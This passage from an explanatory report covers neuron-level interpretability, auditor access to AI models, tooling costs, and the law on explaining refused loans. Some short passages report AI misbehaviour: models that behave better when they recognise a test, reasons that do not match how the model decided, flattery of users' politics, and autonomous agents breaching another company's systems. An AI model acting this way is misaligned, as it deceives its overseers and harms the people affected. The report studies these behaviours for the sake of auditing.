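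### The return to neurons

Transcoders and autoencoders approximate a model, and they would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons were readable. Cammarata's October 2026 essay argues that most neurons are readable, both in language models and in the image networks it re-examines.

In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have its own meaning, so the essay counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

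The 90% is far higher than the 1.7% of 2023, but the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata admits that the new figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and steam engines. The checking tool listed some seemingly unrelated jobs for this neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". Corrections like this are reasonable, but a researcher who looks for a connection will often find one, so the 90% should be tested by checking whether the labels predict new cases.

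Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues, all from Goodfire, provide several such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few small subnetworks called experts.

They first checked how many neurons the model needs. For each token, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the weak activations hardly matter, a label that covers only the strong ones may be good enough.

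They then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare role related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

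- A model that saw only the description predicted whether the neuron would respond strongly to a passage, with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- The agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

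The first test is fairly easy because the comparison passages were random. A description as vague as "American places" might separate a passage about Colorado from a random one, but not from one about Utah. The second result is stronger evidence because the description has to predict how active the neuron is at each token. The third is the closest text equivalent of feature visualisation. An AI agent writes whole passages, which avoids the problem of moving gradually between words and produces readable examples. Like optimised images, though, these passages show only what happens at the highest activations.

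### What neurons are useful for

Shone, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John".

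In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

This is consistent with the older findings. A user still has to learn a list of unrelated occasions to know when the "John" neuron will activate, but can much more easily find out what it contributed to one output.

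*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion post by Shone and Dunlap (2026), tests whether neurons help with practical safety work. They chose neurons by reading their descriptions and the passages that activate them most strongly, without labelled examples or a trained dictionary. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with thousands of labelled cases would probably do better to train a classifier. The neurons would be more useful to an auditor who has no labels or does not yet know what to look for.

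Steering a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped auditors find hidden behaviour. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

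That kind of comparison could suit a bank that buys an adapted version of an open model, provided the supplier shares the adapted weights.

### Objections to the return

Even if a model's neurons are readable, it can need far too many for anyone to read them all. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's limit of 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

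In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token rose.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14,000 neurons (270M) | 286,000 neurons (27B) | 20.5 times |
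| Qwen3 | 31,000 neurons (0.6B) | 187,000 neurons (14B) | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 45,000 neurons (1B) | 105,000 neurons (7B) | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 121,000 neurons (2B) | 170,000 neurons (8B) | 1.4 times |

A person would need more than three days without a break to read the neuron descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model, at one second per neuron. Software can shorten the list for a particular question. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing earlier that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. The neuron counts also make larger models look slightly worse than they are, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error.

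The study also re-examined Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, which is still a small share, but the original figure made the model look sparser than it is.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach an expert. An expert that receives mostly tokens about law will seem to have neurons very specific to law. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The study measured only how many neurons matter, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate.

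*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that three other researchers criticised the essay's broader message. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. According to Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

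These comments date from October, before Goodfire published its technical paper. The paper answers part of Potts's objection by testing the descriptions against measured activations. It does much less to answer Hilton's, because even an accurate label for every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce a response. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far.

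In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is also unclear how far the results apply to closed models, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

Two of the teams that built the main open tools have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems, with measurable results. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, but now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted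 behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading that reasoning may reveal less.

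## Model access, computing cost and software upkeep

Researchers could test descriptions of Qwen's neurons because Alibaba publishes the model's weights. A third party that has to explain a particular model may not have access to its weights. It also needs enough computing power and a tool that still runs.

### What each tool needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and other information about how the developer built the model.

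| What the auditor can get | Level | Tools this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Black-box | LIME, sampled Shapley values |
| Probabilities of output tokens | Grey-box | Captum's scores for parts of a prompt |
| Activations | Grey-box | Sparse autoencoders, probes, searching a dataset for what activates a unit |
| Gradients | White-box | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, feature visualisation |
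| Weights, or the ability to run any procedure on them | White-box | Circuit tracing, editing the model |
| Training data and records | Outside-the-box | Tracing behaviour to training examples |

The missing gradients matter more for larger inputs. An auditor can estimate a gradient by changing each input number slightly and querying the model again. For a credit model with 20 inputs, integrated gradients with 50 steps would take about 1,050 queries, which is often practical. For a colour image made of 150,000 numbers, it would take about 7.5 million queries, while someone with the weights would need 50 backward passes.

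### What a paid interface leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models through interfaces that return text but no activations or gradients. The developer may also put filters before or after the model, and an outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

Asking a language model for its reasons does not make up for a lack of access to its internals. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons models give tend not to match how they reached their answers. They also cite research in which black-box explanation methods misidentified which inputs caused an output.

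For example, a model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only try prompts and look for flattery, but one with access to the activations could also test whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier could read the user's politics from the activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to them. But a classifier can also fail because it is too simple or has too few examples, so one failed attempt is only weak evidence.

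Black-box access is more useful when the question is only about outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true for the inputs the auditor tried, if the company gives auditors the same model as everyone else.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. The value of access depended on the task:

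- **Estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups.** More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access did. This makes sense, because the gap depends only on outputs.
- **Detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input.** Access was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most.
- **Detecting lies by four language models.** The first step into the hidden layers was crucial. For kinds of lies that were missing from the training data, more access did not always help, but a larger auditing network did.

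The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and those in the first task had only five inputs. The results may not carry over to a large diagnostic network. They do suggest that a bank checking for unequal treatment could settle for more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but that more queries would be a poor substitute if the bank suspected the supplier of cheating.

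### Why a similar open model is not enough

An auditor who cannot inspect a closed model might study an open one of similar ability instead, and some findings transfer to the closed model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising a prompt on an open model and then trying it on the closed ones.

Researchers can check whether an attack works on a closed model by sending it to the model, but they can't check a claim about the model's internal features that way, because networks with identical outputs can compute them differently. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation gave different explanations for two toy networks that both computed x1 + x2, because they computed the sum in different ways.

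An auditor can still use an open model to choose what to test on a closed one. If the open model's attribution graph traces a loan decision to the applicant's postcode, the auditor can change the postcode in queries to the closed model, though the result would not show which internal features are responsible. The auditor learns nothing about the closed model if the open one does not use the postcode.

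### What access outside evaluators had by 2026

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators of leading models had no more access than ordinary users in December 2025. A few collaborations with government institutes provided more access, for example to the model's written reasoning, but access to internals remained very limited. Companies also often updated their systems without letting evaluators repeat their tests.

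Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access matches the code's current "best practice" and that white-box access falls under its category of more innovative methods.

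Access was still voluntary in May 2026, when Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argued that evaluators need access to activations because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken signs of such recognition at a rate of 6.5% and signs in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo Research has an interest in deeper access because it conducts such evaluations, but the figures suggest that a model's text can omit much of what its activations reveal.

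Outside investigators did not get full access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

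Companies could give auditors more access without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that run an auditor's procedures on the company's servers, or secure rooms at its offices like those inspectors use in other industries. A bank or hospital may have more influence than a safety evaluator because it can make access a condition of buying the model.

### What the computing costs

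Attribution usually takes little computing time for someone who has the model. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compared six libraries and found that all of them could explain an output within a few seconds, even for deep networks with several large images as inputs.

Sampled Shapley values can require much more computation. With 30 features and 200 random orders, the software needs about 6,000 model runs. A credit model that takes a millisecond per run would finish in six seconds. A language model that takes two seconds per answer would need more than three hours if it handled one query at a time, and the auditor would pay for 6,000 queries.

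Training a sparse autoencoder costs even more, though a university group can afford to train a single one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a training time of about 24 hours on one A100, a graphics card for data centres. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training an autoencoder for one layer of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters took 116 GPU hours. Training one for a slightly smaller Qwen model on the same texts took 352 GPU hours, so a model's size is a poor guide to the cost. If an A100 cost $2 an hour to rent, these two autoencoders would cost about $230 and $700, and covering all 28 layers of the first model would cost about $6,500.

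Most third parties have far too little computing power and storage to produce autoencoder collections as large as the biggest published ones. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders, using over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and Google DeepMind stored about five times as much for Gemma Scope 2. Even at this scale, storing the activations was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

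A group that trains only a few autoencoders can avoid storing activations by computing them during training. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes this method, which allows a single A100 to train an autoencoder for a model with 8 billion parameters. But the software has to compute the activations again for every autoencoder of a different size at the same place in the model.

Most outsiders will therefore look for a published dictionary, but their choice is limited. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists collections for Llama 3.1 8B and for the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Many of these dictionaries fit the base model, whereas most products use the version later trained to follow instructions. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries for only three of the 42 layers. A bank that has trained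 the model further on its own data would have to check whether any of them still fits.

### Inspecting a large model remotely

Some open models are too big for most outsiders to run. A model with 530 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, which takes at least 14 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that researchers mostly studied models much weaker than the best open ones. Of the papers since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

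The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that keeps large models loaded on shared hardware. A user writes an experiment with the library NNsight, for example to set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value and see how the next word changes. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF. NDIF runs the operations inside the model and returns only the values the user asked to save. Several people can use the same copy of a model at once because no experiment changes it permanently.

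In tests on models with up to 66 billion parameters, the remote service was faster than the researchers' own computing node for models with 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, sending the request took more time than the service saved.

NDIF offers only the models it hosts, so researchers cannot use it to examine the internals of Claude or GPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that commercial developers could adopt the same design while keeping their weights secret. This would be difficult to do safely because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a user can reconstruct the weights from some internal values.

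Privacy is another obstacle, because users must send their input to the server along with the experiment. A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' scans to a shared research service. It could install NDIF's free code on its own machines, but would then have to pay for the hardware.

### Software that stops working

Explanation software depends on other software that keeps changing. Lucid needs TensorFlow 1, which Google replaced in 2019. Some of Xplique's methods may fail with newer versions of Keras, a library for building neural networks, according to its documentation.

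When Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues (2021) built *VitrAI*, a website that demonstrates explanation methods, they found that two popular toolkits did not support TensorFlow 2. They warned that users might have to retrain existing models to make them compatible. Retraining would not help an auditor, who needs to examine the model that made the decisions.

One of those toolkits, iNNvestigate, later added support for TensorFlow 2, but compatibility problems remained. In 2023, innsight's developers needed three separate Python environments to compare six libraries. The original DeepLIFT package required Python 3.6, which had stopped receiving security fixes in 2021, so a hospital's IT department might reasonably refuse to install the package.

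New model designs can also break interpretability tools. Many tools attach "hooks", pieces of code that read or change the numbers at a named place in the network, and a hook fails if a new model lacks that place or uses another name for it. TransformerLens, a library for language models, avoids this by converting each supported model to a standard format. The conversion slows loading. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured about 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B with TransformerLens, compared with 4.5 to 6 seconds for three other libraries. Zennit also adapts some models before applying its rules, and *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* reports that no comparable framework did so in 2021.

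Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, presents a newer library for models with several inputs or outputs and compares it with six others.

| Library | Works with any PyTorch model | Ready-made methods | Code covered by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Yes | 35+ | 93% |
| TDHook | Yes | 25+ | 95% |
| Zennit | Yes | 15+ | 99% |
| Inseq | No | 15+ | – |
| TransformerLens | No | 0 | 75% |
| NNsight | Yes | 0 | – |
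| pyvene | Yes | 0 | – |

The last column shows how much of each library's code runs during its automatic tests. High coverage makes developers more likely to notice when an update breaks something, but it does not show that the library's results are correct.

Poupart acknowledges that the features compared highlight TDHook's strengths, and recommends Captum to people who mainly want a wide choice of attribution methods. TDHook ran integrated gradients up to twice as fast as Captum when explaining several outputs at once. It also depends on only two libraries, PyTorch and one for handling groups of arrays, so fewer changes to other software can break it.

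### The same method in different libraries

Two libraries can give different scores for the same method, model and input. The developers of innsight compared their results with those of five other libraries on 1,600 small, untrained networks. Most scores agreed to within a millionth, and the larger differences usually had an identifiable cause:

- For integrated gradients, innsight measures the gradient at the end of each step along the path, while the DeepLIFT package measures it in the middle.
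- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, gave different scores in SHAP than in Captum and innsight. The main reason was how SHAP handles layers that keep only the largest of several values.
- For one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, iNNvestigate treats the constants that a layer adds to its sums differently.

In the earlier fire alarm example with 20 steps, measuring in the middle of each step gives smoke and heat the correct 0.5 each, while measuring at the end gives them 0.525 each. Using more steps shrinks the error from this first difference but does not remove the other two differences, which come from different definitions.

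The close agreement suggests that these libraries do the basic arithmetic correctly. But the test used shallow networks and only common types of layer, so it is weaker evidence about the large or unusual models that third parties may have to explain.

### Who answers for an error

The developers of free tools generally accept no liability for mistakes. SHAP's MIT licence and Captum's BSD licence both exclude warranties and claims for damage. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which has similar terms. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence, so a company that uses them with Gemma Scope has to check both licences.

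These terms do not release a bank or hospital from its duties to applicants or patients. If a bug in a volunteer's code puts the wrong reason in a refusal letter, the bank will probably have to deal with the complaint. A bank that buys explanation software from a supplier can try to negotiate a warranty, but the supplier may be using the same free libraries.

A company can catch some of these errors by recording the exact version of every library it uses and saving the explanations for a few hundred past cases. After each update, it can rerun the same model on those cases with the same settings and random seed. If the scores change, the cause is probably the software, and the company should find out which version was right before sending the next letter.

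## Explaining a refused loan: the law and the toolkit

A lender that has checked its software still has to decide which reasons to put in a refusal letter. Both the United States and the European Union regulate these letters, but neither prescribes SHAP or any other method. Someone at the lender has to turn attribution scores into reasons an applicant can understand and a regulator will accept.

### What American law requires

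Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant and must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The rule, as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

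The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Four points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* matter most for explanation software:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
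- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

The law requires accuracy but very little detail. A letter complies if it gives four correct but uninformative phrases, but it probably breaks the rule if it names the wrong factor, even if the lender relied on its software in good faith.

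The CFPB used to spell out what this meant for complex models. Its Circular 2022-03, quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2022), warned that lenders could not excuse themselves by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe the refusal.

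The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to discrimination claims, special lending programmes and deadlines for small-business lending, but none to refusal letters.

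Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 and that it holds lenders fully responsible for explaining complex models. This is weak evidence for an official document, because it comes from a trade column by the head of a company that sells risk-management tools to the mortgage industry. Liput may have confused the circular with Circular 2022-03, which also dates from May and closely matches the description. A new circular would also be somewhat surprising, because the bureau had withdrawn the 2022 circular that set up its system of circulars. A lender should find the document before citing it, though the lender's duties would be much the same whether or not the new circular exists.

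Some states go further. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show applicants all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. With that data, the applicant from the start of this report whose credit file contained an error could find the error even if the stated reason for the refusal was wrong. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

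### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how this right applies to credit scores. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case involved Article 15, on access to personal data, and Article 22, on automated decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

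According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

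The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A simplified model that imitates the real one, as in LIME, would meet this requirement only if the imitation were accurate for that customer. The ruling also requires more than Regulation B, which accepts a reason such as "length of residence" that tells the customer which data counted but not how it affected the decision.

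If a company objects to the request on trade secret grounds, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This precedent is useful to third-party auditors, although the right of access belongs to the customer.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the deployer, the organisation using an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit assessment. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions made solely by automated means, Article 86 can also apply when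 a bank employee makes the final decision.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, written before the act was amended, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these systems include credit assessment. However, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the regulation does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the regulation does not address keep their original dates, which suggests Article 86 has applied since August.

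But the Article 86 right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. It could also cite the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system was in use before the Chapter III rules apply, the act covers the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A credit model introduced in 2025 and not significantly redesigned might therefore stay outside Article 86 even in 2028. The amended articles do not settle these questions, so for now the GDPR is probably the firmer basis for a refused applicant's request.

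| Rule | Who must explain | What the applicant can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The lender | Specific and accurate principal reasons | In force |
| Colorado's AI law | The bank | Notice of AI use, the data behind a refusal, a chance to correct it | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Whoever controls the data processing, including a credit-rating company | Which data counted and how | In force |
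| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

### From SHAP values to a list of reasons

Suppose an American lender uses a model made of decision trees with 40 inputs and wants to write its refusal letters with SHAP. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the credit score before any conversion to a probability.
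2. Choose a background sample, the group of people with whom SHAP compares the applicant.
3. Compute a SHAP value for each of the 40 inputs.
4. Add up the values of inputs that an applicant would regard as the same thing.
5. Drop the groups that raised the score, sort the rest by size and keep up to four.
6. Replace each group with a phrase from a prepared table, such as "late payments on existing accounts".

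The fourth step can change the main reason. Suppose payments 30, 60 and 90 days late lowered the score by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and existing debt lowered it by 0.15. Debt is the main reason if the lender treats all four inputs separately, but late payments are the main reason if the lender combines them, because together they lowered the score by 0.27. Combining them makes sense here because an applicant would gain little from reading about late payments three times, but the lender should choose the groups before it sees the results.

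Regulation B provides another argument for having SHAP fill in each missing feature independently. A method that follows correlations can credit an input that the model never uses, as in the fire alarm example. That input would be an inaccurate reason in a refusal letter, because the commentary allows only factors that the system actually scored.

SHAP explains only the model it is given, and a lender's decision often involves more than a model. Many lenders automatically refuse certain applicants, such as anyone with a recent bankruptcy. The commentary requires the lender to disclose such a factor, but SHAP will not show it if the rule runs outside the model. If an application with a borderline score goes to an employee who refuses it, the reasons must come from both the model and the employee's assessment.

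A lender that feeds a credit bureau's score into its own model may find that SHAP ranks "credit score" as the top reason for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, another federal law, separately requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score it used, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. Copying those factors into the letter does not satisfy Regulation B, so the lender must still work out its own specific reasons.

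### Three comparisons, two main reasons

The choice of background sample is the least visible part of the procedure, and it can change the main reason even for a model that anyone can check by hand. Take a lender that calculates

score = 3a + 2b + 2c

where a is repayment history, b is length of employment and c is savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The pass mark is 4.0. An applicant with values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 scores 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.5, and the lender refuses the loan.

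For a formula like this, SHAP with independently filled features multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and a comparison group's average. The average applicant has 0.6 for repayment history, 0.6 for employment and 0.4 for savings. Compared with that average, the refused applicant loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points on repayment history, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 on employment and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 on savings, so employment is the main reason. A typical approved applicant has 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Compared with those values, the losses are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so repayment history is the main reason.

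Both sets of scores are exact, but one explains why this applicant scored lower than applicants in general, and the other explains why they scored lower than people who usually get loans.

The commentary to Regulation B accepts various methods for identifying the reasons for a refusal and describes two in detail. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For a model that simply adds up points, either method is the same calculation as SHAP with the chosen comparison group as the background sample. Typical approved applicants match neither group, because most of them scored well above the pass mark.

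The table adds an invented group of applicants who only just passed.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Lost on repayment history | Lost on employment | Lost on savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) | 3.8 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Applicants who just passed (0.7, 0.55, 0.4) | 4.0 | 0.6 | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| Typical approved applicants (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.7 | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

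A letter about this model could list all three factors, so the order would matter little. For a model with 40 inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which four reasons the applicant sees. The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. A lender that compares refused applicants with typical approved ones would have to check that its results meet this standard for its own model.

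A lender could easily use the wrong comparison group without noticing. People often take SHAP's background sample from the training data, which for a credit model may consist mostly of approved applicants, because a lender only knows who repaid among the people it lent to.

Applicants who narrowly passed seem more useful for explaining a refusal than the other group in the commentary, all applicants. The average applicant in the example scores 3.8, which is below the pass mark, so someone who matched the average on every factor would still not get the loan. However, few applicants may score close to the pass mark, and their averages can then shift a lot from month to month.

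### A reason is not advice

An applicant who reads that length of employment was the main reason may conclude that they should stay in their job and apply again. That does not follow. They need 1.5 more points, and there are several ways to get them:

- Raise repayment history from 0.5 to 1.0.
- Raise length of employment from 0.2 to 0.95.
- Raise repayment history to 0.8 and length of employment to 0.5.

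Savings alone would not be enough, since even the highest possible value would bring the total to only 3.9.

Each item on this list is a counterfactual explanation, a description of a changed application that the lender would have approved. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in their 2017 article *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their software looks for a changed application x′ that minimises

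λ · (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model, y is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far the application has to change. A large λ forces the search to reach the required score, and minimizing d keeps the change small.

A counterfactual needs a definition of a "small" change rather than a comparison group, which raises a similar problem. If a change of 0.1 counts the same for every feature, raising repayment history by 0.5 is a smaller change than raising length of employment by 0.75. Wachter and colleagues instead suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If repayment history typically varies by 0.1 and length of employment by 0.3, the distances become 5 and 2.5, so the advice switches from repayment history to length of employment.

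One large advantage of counterfactuals over attribution scores is that the lender can check them by running the model on the changed application and seeing whether the score reaches 4.0. The lender also doesn't have to reveal the formula, so counterfactuals appeal to companies with trade secrets. The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data comes close to recommending counterfactuals, although a company could also follow it by describing how the score varies with each item. Regulation B does not require any such advice.

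A person may not be able to act on a counterfactual as stated, because changing one feature often changes others, as Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job and raises their savings from 0.3 to 0.5, which adds 0.4 points. Changing jobs also reduces their length of employment from 0.2 to 0, which removes 0.4 points, so their score is still 2.5.

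Sometimes there is no realistic path to approval. If the applicant could raise the three values to at most 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 within a year, their score would reach only 3.7. The lender could still give accurate reasons for the refusal, but any advice promising approval within a year would be false.

Advice can also go out of date. If the lender raises the pass mark to 4.2 while the applicant is improving their score to 4.0, it will refuse them again even though they did what the letter suggested. A lender that offers counterfactuals should state how long it will honour them, or say that they describe only the original decision.

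### Tests on credit data

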